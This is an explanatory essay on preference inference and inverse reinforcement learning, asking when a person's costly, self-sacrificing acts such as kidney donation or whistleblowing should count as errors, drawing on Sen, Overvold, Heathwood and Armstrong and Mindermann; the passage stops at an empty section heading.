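# When observed human self-sacrifice should count as error in preference inference

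## What preference inference makes of a costly act

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people value from what they do. Economists infer the tastes of car buyers from the cars they buy. Engineers infer a skilled driver's goals from the way she steers, so that a machine can pursue the same goals. All such inference rests on the assumption that people mostly choose what they want.

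Self-sacrifice makes that assumption harder to hold. A self-sacrificing act is one that a person expects to be costly to themselves and does for others or for a principle. Someone who gives up money, health or a career in this way may be revealing what matters most to them. But people also do costly things by mistake, and a system built to help them should respond very differently in the two cases. An error here means a choice that falls short of the person's own values, as the system models them. An act is not an error just because an onlooker thinks it foolish. Self-sacrifice is also hard to identify, because an observer can see the cost but not whether the person expected it.

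### Three costly acts

CBS News' *A 13-year-old's kidney was failing, then a stranger stepped in* reports that Tim Fitzpatrick, the father of a chronically ill child, saw the story of a boy who needed a kidney and "felt compelled to help". Most readers will take that as generosity, but people also use "compelled" for things they could not stop themselves doing.

Transplant staff disagree about people who donate a kidney to a stranger. Zuchowski, Mamode and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Staff Attitudes Towards Unspecified Kidney Donors in the United Kingdom*, interviewed 59 professionals at six centres. One held that anyone with the capacity to consent should be free to donate. Another did not believe in altruistic donation, since donors must get some validation or purpose out of it. Others worried about mental illness, or about how much a 23-year-old can know of life. In Britain, a psychological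 assessment is mandatory for people who give to strangers and optional for people who give to someone they know. Yet one interviewee recalled a man who had come forward for a relative only because his sister told him to, and who did not want to do it. The amount of checking seems to depend on how odd the act looks, which is a poor guide to how likely it is to be a mistake.

Close examination of a sacrifice can yield mixed evidence, because a person with impulsive traits can still make a considered choice. Marşap and Ekmekci (2026), in *Psychiatric Assessment of a Non-Related Altruistic Living Kidney Donor*, describe a 53-year-old man who offered a kidney to someone he had known from the neighbourhood since childhood. Doctors saw him nine times in 12 days. Psychological tests pointed to possible narcissistic and impulsive traits, but the doctors found his motive consistent and free of coercion,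 and they approved the donation.

Whistleblowing can be financially costly. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, surveyed 92 people who had left their role after speaking up, many of whom they reached through advocacy groups. Speaking up had cost them £216,987 each on average, and 67% of those who gave details were earning less. Ninety percent had tried to raise their concerns more than twice, which fits acting on principle better than acting in a moment of temper. They could also have repeatedly failed to foresee the consequences, because the survey measured what disclosure cost and not what people had expected it to cost. Employers may have something to gain from explaining the act as a symptom of illness. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a review of earlier studies, lists psychiatric referral among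 the reprisals against health workers who reported misconduct.

The last act is a small one in a laboratory, giving away money in the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player some money to divide with a recipient who has no say, and the player earns the most by keeping everything. *The effect of conversation on altruism* reports that a meta-analysis of 131 studies by Engel found that players gave away 28.35% on average, with clusters at nothing and at half. About 64% gave something, according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. Those players may value fairness or the other person's gain. They may also have done what they thought the experimenter wanted, or given in order to think well of themselves. A few may have misread the instructions.

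### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

A simplified version of the game can show how a machine would handle this. A person has 10 units of money and can either keep them or give them up so that a stranger gets 30.

In some experiments, a gift costs the giver more or less than it delivers to the recipient. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, researchers offered people £10 for completing a survey, let them sign over some or all of it to someone else, and doubled whatever went to a friend or a charity. In *FOR LOVE OR REWARD?*, players shared 50% of their tokens when a gift cost them less than it delivered, and 30% when it cost them more.

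Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward function gives each possible outcome a numerical score that represents how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the scores and the machine finds the behaviour that earns the most. Ng and Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

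The algorithm first needs a description of the situation. A state is how things stand. Here, the person holds 10 units and has received the offer. The actions are keeping and giving. A transition rule specifies the result of each action. Keeping leaves the person with 10 units and the stranger with nothing, while giving leaves the person with nothing and the stranger with 30.

Preference inference also needs a planner, meaning whatever turns a reward function into action. The term comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. A perfect planner would always choose the option with the higher reward, but people sometimes don't because they forget, misjudge or get distracted.

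Suppose the system considers two candidate reward functions. One counts only the person's own money, so keeping scores 10 and giving scores 0. The other counts the stranger's money equally, so keeping scores 10 and giving scores 30. The system starts with equal probability on each candidate, and the planner picks the higher-scoring option nine times in ten. If the person gives, that act had a probability of 0.1 under the self-interested candidate and 0.9 under the other, so the system now puts 90% on the candidate that counts the stranger's money. A second gift raises this to nearly 99%.

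That confidence depends on how accurate the planner is. A person who cares only about their own money but has mixed up the two boxes on the form would also tick "give" nine times in ten. Once the system admits this candidate, more gifts of the same kind cannot distinguish it from the generous one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, behaviour alone cannot single out one pair of planner and reward function.

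The designer chooses the candidate preferences. In the standard set-up, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the reward function has adjustable parameters, and the algorithm searches for the settings that best explain the observed behavior. It cannot infer that a person cared about something that no parameter represents.

In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes a person's values directly. Their example is someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation supports a different conclusion about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex, which may not be evidence of his values at all. Software that labels the movements in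 a video as actions will determine whether the blow counts as evidence, even if nobody has considered whether it should.

### Why a system would not simply copy

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the system just copied what people do. Direct imitation fits a rule from situations to actions, without needing to explain why people act. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes IRL as an attempt to answer the "why" question. Armstrong and Mindermann say this extra work is worthwhile when the system has to do better than the people it learned from, act in surroundings they never faced, or be open to inspection.

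There is decent evidence for the point about new surroundings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. A controller trained by imitation failed completely, while one that used a separately learned reward function developed a new crawling gait. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But nobody disputes that the ant is supposed to move forward or that drivers want to arrive, so these successes are weak evidence that IRL can interpret an act whose purpose is in doubt.

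The same advantage appears in the choice between keeping 10 and giving a stranger 30. A system that copies the person's decision to give will give on their behalf when a similar offer comes along. If the stranger would get only 5, the copying system can rely only on how closely the new offer resembles the old one. The reward function that counts both people equally implies keeping the money, because 10 is more than 5.

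Copying a person's behavior also reproduces their mistakes along with their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse whatever he does. A system that predicted Bob perfectly might offer him cigarettes. They think a good assistant would not, and that this would not impose on Bob, because he could smoke in every imaginable circumstance without valuing it. Similarly, someone who gives every time, on any terms, is easy to predict but may or may not value giving.

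### Selfish and clumsy, or eager to be poor

Leaving the stranger out of the reward function produces two opposite failures. The first is treating generosity as error. Suppose the reward function contains only the person's own money, multiplied by a weight that the algorithm sets. The person chooses ten times between keeping money and giving it to the stranger, and gives four times. Because the person keeps the money more often, the best-fitting weight is positive. Giving then lowers the person's reward, so the system attributes the four gifts to unreliable planning and infers that the person is selfish and error-prone.

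An assistant that treated the person's giving as an error would try to prevent it. It might make keeping the money the default, put a confirmation screen in front of every gift, and filter out appeals from charities. The system would record an improvement because the person had more money, even though they had less of what they wanted.

If the person gives money away nine times in ten, error can't explain it. Someone choosing by coin toss would give only half the time, and the usual models of noisy choice never make the worse option more likely than the better one. The only remaining way to fit the record is to make the weight on money negative, so the system infers that the person wants to be poorer.

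A reward function that values the person's own losses fits the data very well, but it does damage when it guides the next decision. It rates burning the 10 units exactly as highly as giving them to someone who will receive 30, because the person ends up with nothing either way. An assistant using it might look for bad bargains on the person's behalf and count each loss as a success.

It is a little alarming that the system can switch from one picture to the other just because the person acts on the same motive more or less often. Neither picture includes the 30 units that reach the stranger. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that actions directly reflect personal rewards, since the same behaviour could come from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate.

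Adding the stranger's gain to the reward function fixes this problem, but it makes a less obvious mistake possible. The system may then attribute every gift to concern for others, even one from a person who expected to get the 10 units back.

### Six explanations of one gift

When a person gives up the 10, at least these explanations compete:

- The person cares what happens to the stranger, and 30 units for the stranger matter more to them than 10 for themselves.
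- The person is following a principle, such as a promise or a rule about sharing windfalls, and would follow it even if they felt nothing for the stranger.
- The person has misunderstood the choice, and believes something false about what they will lose or what the stranger will get.
- The person acted on an impulse, before weighing the gift against anything else they wanted.
- The person gave way to pressure from someone who was watching, asking or expecting.
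- The person takes too low a view of their own claims, and gives because their own needs hardly seem to them to count.

The same gift can have more than one explanation. Someone may care about a stranger and still give them more than they meant to because a friend was in the room.

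## Decide what the act would be an error about

An error has to be about something. Someone who gives away 10 units so that a stranger gets 30 may correctly judge what the gift will do for the stranger but misjudge what it will do to their own rent money. Whether the gift was a mistake depends on what the reward function describes, and a designer can easily call its numbers "preferences" and leave that unspecified.

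"Preference" can mean what a person chooses, what they value all things considered, or what is good for them. The difference matters a great deal for self-sacrifice, because a person can choose and value an act that leaves them worse off. It hardly matters for car journeys, where people mostly choose a route that they value and that is good for them.

### The same act under each standard

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her employer faked a safety test. She expects to lose her job over it, and she does. She had thought for weeks and decided reporting mattered more to her than the job, although she knew she would probably be happier if she kept quiet.

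If her preferences are whatever she chooses, she could not have made an error. Messerli and Reuter point out in *Decisions Against Preferences* that revealed preference theorists assume decisions reflect preferences, which leaves no conceptual gap between the two. On this view, the fact that she reported shows that she preferred to report, and it would show the same if she had wrongly believed that the report was anonymous. That is an odd result for a system whose job is to help her.

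If her preferences are what she values all things considered, she again made no error, but this time that conclusion depends on facts about her. Reporting would have been a mistake if she had believed the report was anonymous and would have preferred to stay silent had she known it wasn't.

If "her preferences" means what is good for her, she probably made an error. She lost her income, and unless a clear conscience makes up for that, she is worse off. An assistant that used this standard would have tried to talk her out of the act.

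Two systems could therefore agree on every fact about the engineer's psychology and still disagree about whether she made a mistake.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Economists could ignore these differences as long as they assumed that people always pursue their own interest, because a choice was then evidence of both preference and welfare. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked that assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977) by distinguishing two ways people can be moved by others.

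Sympathy, in Sen's sense, is concern for others that affects one's own welfare. His example, which Peacock (2019) quotes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, is a person who feels sick because they know others are being tortured. Sen called acting on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because the helper is pleased at others' pleasure and pained by their pain. On Peacock's reading, sympathy also requires that the person know how the other is doing. So a giver who feels happy about 30 units that never reached the stranger is not sympathising in Sen's sense.

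Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe commitment, by contrast, as behaviour whose motive is unrelated to the person's own welfare, however broadly one defines welfare. Their example is someone who "feels compelled to intervene" even though it leaves them worse off. Tim Fitzpatrick, the father who responded to the story of a boy who needed a kidney, also "felt compelled". Under Sen's distinction, that word could refer to commitment as well as to generosity or loss of control.

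A model can accommodate sympathy fairly easily, since the other person's gain also makes the helper better off. Commitment is harder because it breaks the link between choice and welfare. If the engineer reported the fake test out of commitment, her choice is no evidence that reporting was good for her. A system that infers welfare from choice will wrongly infer that she benefited, and one that assumes people choose what is good for them will record her choice as a mistake.

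Peacock argues that a choice is committed because of the reason for it, not its effect on welfare. On this view, a system can't identify commitment by waiting to see whether the person ends up worse off. The engineer might get a better job through the publicity, but she would still have acted from commitment if the job had nothing to do with why she reported.

Sen argued in *Rational Fools* that the self-interest assumption can't be protected by calling every departure from it irrational, because relabelling the behaviour "does not change the relevance of these criticisms". The error term in a model of choice can relabel behaviour in the same way, while also quantifying the departure.

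### Hausman's single ranking and Pettit's two kinds of desire

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that economists neglect commitment, but in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) he argues that they can describe it with one notion of preference and a careful analysis of the many things that shape it. In a later formulation that Messerli and Reuter quote, saying that Jill prefers x to y means that she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on how much she values them. On this view, the engineer considered her duty to the public, ranked reporting higher because of it, and chose the option she ranked highest.

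Where a model should represent duty depends on this dispute. If Hausman is right, duty belongs in the reward function with money and affection. If Sen is right, the engineer could rank silence above reporting and still report for a good reason. A model with only a reward function and a planner can account for that choice only through the planner, so it will treat her report as a failure to do what she wanted.

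The philosopher Philip Pettit also accepts that commitment is real and thinks rational choice theory can accommodate it. According to Peter and Schmid, he believes Sen misreads the theory in the same way as the economists Sen criticises. Pettit's alternative separates "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, a person feels the first kind as a pull, while the second kind moves the person without any such feeling. The engineer may feel no wish to ring the regulator and still want to do it in the second sense.

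In 1985 Sen added the claim that committed people may not be acting on their own goals at all. Pettit objects to this claim most strongly, but Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks it makes sense for goals that people hold jointly. A worker who loses a week's pay in a strike may be pursuing a union goal that they would not have had alone. If that is right, a system that builds each person's reward function only from their private goals will be unable to explain why the worker went on strike, and it will probably treat the lost pay as a mistake.

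Hausman's view is the most convenient of these for preference inference because it leaves only one ranking to infer. That convenience is a reason to build models this way, but it isn't evidence that people actually have a single ranking.

### Promise-keepers who rated the lake higher

Messerli and Reuter tested whether people choose against their own rankings. Participants imagined they had agreed to help an acquaintance, or a colleague in another version, move furniture at ten the next morning. At eight, friends call and invite them to spend a beautiful summer day at a lake. Participants rated how valuable each option was from 0 to 10, all things considered and regardless of what they would decide. Then they said what they would do. A control group chose between a beach holiday and a city trip, with no promise involved.

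The first study had 115 participants. About 31% of those who would help with the move had rated the day at the lake more valuable. The pattern of answers differed significantly from the control group's in both versions (p = 0.013). Messerli and Reuter conclude, as Sen did, that commitments sometimes guide choice directly rather than through preferences.

They also notice that these promise-keepers fit the philosopher Donald Davidson's well-known definition of weakness of will: they act intentionally while judging that some other available act would be better, all things considered. But it would be strange to call someone weak-willed for turning up at ten, as promised, to carry a washing machine. A system that applied the definition mechanically would record their reliability as a defect.

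The obvious objection is that participants may have read "valuable" too narrowly, rating how much they would enjoy each day, or how good it would be for them, and leaving out the value they put on keeping their word. If so, they chose what they valued most, and Hausman has nothing to explain.

Messerli and Reuter tested this objection in a second study with 98 participants. Before rating anything, participants read that valuing an option means taking all its positive and negative aspects into account, with a week's trip to Europe as the example. If the objection were right, the share of helpers who rated the lake higher should have dropped substantially. It rose from 31.4% to 36.6% in the acquaintance version and fell from 31.3% to 26.3% in the colleague version.

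This is decent evidence that people had not simply forgotten the drawbacks of going to the lake, but much weaker evidence against the narrow reading. The example lists relaxation, new food, a story to tell friends, jet lag, missing one's family and missing an important meeting. These all concern how the trip goes for the traveller, and none is plainly about what the traveller owes anyone. A participant who took "valuable" to mean "good for me" would have had no reason to change their mind after reading the example. Messerli and Reuter considered describing the lake option as breaking a promise, but decided against it because the phrase is so negative. That wording would have tested the objection more directly.

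The groups were also small. In one group of the first study, 31 percent of the helpers was about a dozen people at most. Nobody had to do heavy work, such as lifting a sofa. Experiments that vary the duty separately from the outcome detect commitment better.

Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to check people's choices against their ratings, because that check would class roughly three in ten of the promise-keepers as mistaken. Before counting their choices as errors, a designer would need to know whether they had rated their own welfare or everything they cared about.

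### Overvold's argument that self-sacrifice is impossible

Sen's target was economists who inferred welfare from choice. Some philosophers had gone further and defined welfare in a way that guaranteed the inference. They identified a person's self-interest with what the person most wants to do, all things considered and with full information. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that on this definition nobody could ever sacrifice anything. With the conditions for self-sacrifice as Mariqueo-Russell (2023) summarises them in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, the argument runs as follows:

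1. A self-sacrificing act is voluntary, the person expects to lose welfare by it, and they correctly see that another available act would be better for them.
2. A voluntary act is what the person most wants to do, all things considered.
3. A person who foresees the loss is informed about what they are giving up.
4. What an informed person most wants to do is what is best for them.
5. So an informed and voluntary act is always best for the person who does it, and no act can meet the conditions in the first step.

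One might object to the second step by saying that people sometimes act from duty and not from desire. Overvold replies that "want" here covers any motivational factor, so a person who acts from duty wants to do their duty.

Overvold's example is a father of four sons who wants more than anything to send them to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, and after careful thought he ends his life so that the policy will pay. Nearly everyone would say that he gave up his own good for his sons, but according to the definition, he did what was best for himself.

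Another problem with the definition is that it allows a person's own act to leave them worse off only if they lacked information or did not act voluntarily. If a system using this definition took it as settled that a kidney donor was worse off after the operation, it would have to conclude that the donor had lacked information or acted involuntarily. It could reach that conclusion without examining what the donor understood.

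Overvold's own remedy was to count a desire towards a person's welfare only if the thing desired could not happen unless that person existed. This includes a wish to eat a good meal but excludes the father's wish for his sons to be educated, so getting what he wants most can still leave him worse off.

This works better for kindness than for principle. *Three Papers in Ethics* (Appel 2021) reports an objection by David Sobel and illustrates it with George, a boy who admits to felling his parents' cherry tree although he expects to suffer heavily for it. George wants to be honest himself, which requires that he exist, so the desire counts towards his welfare and his confession again fails to count as a sacrifice. Appel is not sure that this is a real counterexample, since a boy who is mainly looking after his own virtue might not be sacrificing himself. But the engineer who could not bear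 to be part of a fraud has the same kind of motive, and many people would call what she did a sacrifice.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, keeps all the desires and rejects the fourth step. On this view, the best life for someone is the one that best satisfies their desires over its whole course, including desires they do not have yet. Suppose the father's wish to send his sons to college is worth 50 when it is satisfied. If he lives, his remaining decades contain satisfied desires worth 300, less 60 for recurring regret about the college. The longer life then scores 240 and the shorter one 50. He knows all this and still prefers the shorter life, because he acts on his current desires. He therefore sacrifices himself knowingly, which is consistent with the theory that welfare is getting what one wants.

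The same method can cast doubt on whether a smaller act was a sacrifice. Heathwood describes Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends on a Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. Whether she lost by it depends on what she would have wanted at the disco. If she would have wanted to hear a particular song and dance with a particular person, she gave something up, but if she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood doubts that she sacrificed anything.

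Heathwood's reply to Overvold is the strongest, but it also makes welfare very hard to infer. We can infer from Alice's choice what she wanted on Friday evening, but not what she would have wanted had the evening gone differently.

Mariqueo-Russell rejects a different assumption, that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. On this account, in many cases of self-sacrifice a weaker altruistic desire moves the person and a stronger desire goes unsatisfied, which explains why sacrifice hurts. This would complicate preference inference. If a system's reward function recorded the strength of desires, the person would repeatedly choose the lower-scoring option, and those choices would look like errors.

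Connie Rosati questions the first step, and with it the idea that self-sacrifice and self-interest must be opposed. Carbonell, who writes about sacrifices that change or damage the self, quotes Rosati's advice "to put the self back into the sacrifice". Appel also questions the first step, but defines self-sacrifice by the act's motive rather than its outcome. If Rosati or Appel is right, a person can sacrifice themselves without ending up worse off overall, and a net loss of welfare neither makes an act a sacrifice nor shows that it was an error.

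### Choosing a standard

Choice is the best standard for pure prediction. A hospital estimating how many people will offer a kidney next year does not need to know whether they should. The standard also lets the designer avoid judging how other people ought to live. But it rules out error by definition, so an assistant that relies on it cannot help the engineer who thought her report was anonymous.

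Welfare is a more defensible standard than its critics sometimes allow. Some people give until they are ill, and others take advantage of them. An assistant that attends only to what such people say they value might help them keep giving. But under a welfare standard, a sacrifice counts as an error simply because it leaves the person worse off, even if they understood and accepted that it would. The designer would also have to pick a theory of welfare, and the father's case shows how much the result depends on that choice.

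A person's all-things-considered preference ranking is the most useful standard for identifying errors, because it allows a sacrifice to be either clear-headed or mistaken. But nobody can observe this ranking directly, and some people may not have a complete one. If Sen is right, the ranking will also omit some commitments, so a designer should represent them explicitly and not leave them to the error term.

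A designer can also explain any act by adding a desire to do that very thing, much as Overvold's broad sense of "want" turns duty into a desire. The standard then matches whatever the person chose, and error becomes impossible again. To prevent this, the ranking has to be checked against evidence besides the act itself, such as whether the person stands by it after informed reconsideration.

A system can use this standard for error and still estimate welfare separately. It would then record the engineer's act as a heavy loss to her, but not as an error. An assistant with both pieces of information could warn her about the loss beforehand and help her find a lawyer and another job, without trying to stop the report.

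## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a sacrifice from a mistake

To measure error against what a person values, all things considered, a system has to infer those values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do so from behaviour alone, even if it has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A policy is a complete rule for what someone does in each situation they could face. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already has the person's exact policy, so watching the person further would add nothing. They define a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the person's policy.

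The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner leads from that reward function to that policy. The proof is short:

1. Pick any policy, such as "always give", and any reward function, such as one that counts only the person's own money.
2. Define a planner that puts out "always give" whatever reward function it takes in.
3. Feed it the reward function from step 1. It puts out "always give", so the pair fits.

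Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial. It works because the definition of a planner doesn't require it to use the reward function. It is very reasonable to think that people take their own wishes into account, but we have to assume it, because someone who ignored their wishes could behave in exactly the same way.

Take the person who can keep 10 units or give them up so that a stranger gets 30, and suppose they always give. All of these explanations fit:

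| Explanation | Score for keeping | Score for giving | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values giving and is competent | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score |
| Values nothing and gives on autopilot | 0 | 0 | Gives, whatever the scores |
| Wants the money and gets every choice backwards | 10 | 0 | Takes the lower score |

If a person gives because they want to and are competent at acting on their preferences, an assistant would help them give. If they give because they reliably do the opposite of what they want, it would try to stop them from giving again. If they give automatically, with no preference either way, it doesn't matter what the assistant does.

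Even when a person gives selectively, their choices don't show whether giving was a sacrifice or a mistake. Suppose the person gives when the stranger would get 30 units of money, but keeps 10 for themselves when the stranger would get only 5. Someone who wanted money for themselves and always chose backwards would have given both times, so these choices rule that explanation out. But they would also fit someone who wants the pair's total to be as small as possible and always chooses backwards. If each unit counts as −1, giving scores −30 and keeping scores −10 in the first offer, while giving scores −5 and keeping scores −10 in the second. Someone who always picks the lower score would give in the first offer and keep the money in the second, just as the person did.

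Putting probabilities on the explanations doesn't remove the problem. The 90% that a system puts on generosity after one gift depends on assuming that people pick the higher-scoring option nine times in ten. If it assumes one time in ten, the same gift puts 90% on selfishness. In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function R is a sum over planners:

P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, planner) × P(planner)

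The last term is the prior probability of each planner, and the sum cannot be computed without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for this prior to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises.

Guessing wrong can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. A theorem from Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Suppose an assistant must choose whether to give or keep something on a person's behalf, and each option scores between −1 and 1. If it gives when the person scores giving at −1 and keeping at 1, the regret is 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin cuts the expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less while both this reward function and its opposite remain possible.

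### Simple explanations include the absurd ones

The backwards giver looks contrived, and scientists routinely prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would solve the problem. They used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing.

Any pair that fits the person already contains the person's policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much shorter to describe than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of these pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

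- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward function of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that charges 1 for doing what the policy does and nothing for anything else.

For the person who always gives, these are the explanations in the table, apart from the scale of the scores. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that all of them are nearly as simple as the simplest possible pair, provided the programming language can express the extra lines briefly. The condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0". They argue, but can't prove, that ordinary languages meet the condition. For instance, picking the highest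 score takes little more than a loop.

They also proved, under the same condition, that every pair has a mirror image of about the same complexity. Start with whatever pair you think is right. Reverse the reward function, so that everything good becomes bad. Then reverse the planner, so that it treats each reward function as the original planner would have treated the opposite one. The two reversals cancel:

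−p(−R) = p(R)

Someone who competently helps strangers behaves the same way as someone who wants to harm strangers and fails every time. The second explanation reverses both the person's preferences and how they act on them, which produces the same policy and makes the description two minus signs longer.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the autopilot explanation stays as simple as before when the measure counts a program's running time, and that the other two do as well if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all of the degenerate pairs, but it probably allows hybrids, such as one in which a person gives on autopilot from Monday to Wednesday and loves giving for the rest of the week.

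Their last step is a conjecture that the sensible pair, the one most people would accept, is much more complex than the simplest pair. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the correct size of the effect for each. For a charitable gift, it would have to specify how much more this person gives when a friend is watching, and how much of the increase is error. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they describe people who, judged by the reward function in the pair, either never fall short or fall short by the same amount at every step.

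Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a famous puzzle involving gambles after hearing an argument. If the answer depends on who is judging, the policy alone can't determine whether behaviour is rational. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

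Critics of the paper reply that the simplest explanation of human behaviour may still be complex, because the behaviour itself is complex. If people do weigh up what they want and plan imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour may be one that simulates that process. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and each degenerate pair would be slightly longer because it would contain the sensible one. The critics add that a similar argument would undermine physics, where "there are no laws, and these events just happen" also fits every observation.

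This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it is weaker against the mirror image. Suppose the two minus signs add ten bits. A rule that halves the odds for each extra bit would then favour the original by about 1,000 to 1, but the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, discusses two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but that hardly matters, because either theory can be used to make predictions. The comparison with physics fails for a generous person and their mirror image, where the choice matters a great deal because helping one would mean thwarting the other.

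### One call at poker

A person who gets everything backwards is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which behaviour is ambiguous and nobody is irrational.

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. That is unlikely on the cards alone, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she calls.

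Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet Alice is rational under both because each is paired with a different belief about Bob's cards.

Suppose Bob does have the tens. Alice has lost a lot of money, and an observer who saw only the call can't tell whether she misjudged his hand or meant to give him the money.

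Armstrong and Mindermann then write out two programs that could be running in Alice's head. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Anyone reading the code can see which Alice wants money and which wants to lose, even though her decision alone doesn't show this.

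The code reveals what a player wants only if its variable names mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning in the second program is really Bob's. The same code then describes a player who wants money and judges by Bob's manner. A brain has no variable names, so someone has to decide which activity stands for "the chance of winning". What people say about their reasons may help, as variable names do. But giving an explanation is also behaviour, so it is part of the policy and the theorem covers it too.

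In practice, we would watch Alice play other hands. If she called even when she knew that Bob's cards beat hers, most people would conclude that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that observers who reason like this already assume a lot about how people work.

### Ambiguities that new situations can reduce

Some of the ambiguity in preference inference is less serious. Doubling every score, or adding the same number to all of them, is harmless because it doesn't change the person's ranking. Other reward functions imply the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, so an experimenter can distinguish them.

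Rawat and Rust describe an important case called reward shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number h to each state, then changes the reward for each action by adding the expected h of the next state and subtracting the h of the present state. Over a sequence of actions these changes cancel out (ignoring any discounting of future rewards), so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose that everyone who gives away the 10 units receives a letter of thanks. One reward function scores the gift at 30, the letter at 0 and keeping the money at 10. If h is −30 for having the letter and 0 for everything else, the shaped reward function scores the gift at 0, the letter at 30 and keeping the money still at 10. Both reward functions imply giving, but the original describes someone who values the stranger's gain, and the shaped one someone who would go to some trouble for a thank-you letter.

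An experimenter can separate the two motives by making gifts anonymous, so that no letter comes. The person who values the stranger's gain still gives, because 30 is more than 10, while the person who wanted the letter keeps the money, because 10 is more than 0. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two environments can be enough to identify the reward function, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them.

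That kind of result depends on knowing how the person turns rewards into choices. Someone who wants money but always chooses the opposite of what they want would give it away with or without the letter. Observing the person in more environments won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already give their system the person's choices in every environment.

Economists face similar problems in discrete choice models, which infer rewards from choices among a limited set of options. If someone gives nine times in ten, the standard model implies that giving is worth about 2.2 units more to them than keeping (the natural logarithm of 0.9 divided by 0.1). That difference could arise because giving is attractive or because keeping is unpleasant. Researchers often assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Setting the reward for keeping at 0 attributes the whole 2.2 to giving,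 so a person who couldn't bear to look mean will appear to love giving. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens when circumstances change. They also point out that scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits any behaviour. This is very close to the degenerate reward for doing whatever the policy does.

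Another common assumption, rational expectations, is that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real odds. This is a very strong assumption for acts that harm the person who does them. Suppose the engineer who reported a faked safety test wrongly believed that the report was anonymous. A model with rational expectations assumes that she knew she would be exposed, and infers that she accepted the risk. Because of that assumption, no data could lead the model to infer a misunderstanding instead.

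Researchers can also assume the reward and infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about their chances. This is reasonable in tennis, but a gift has no agreed score that researchers could use to infer the giver's beliefs.

### What the replies assume

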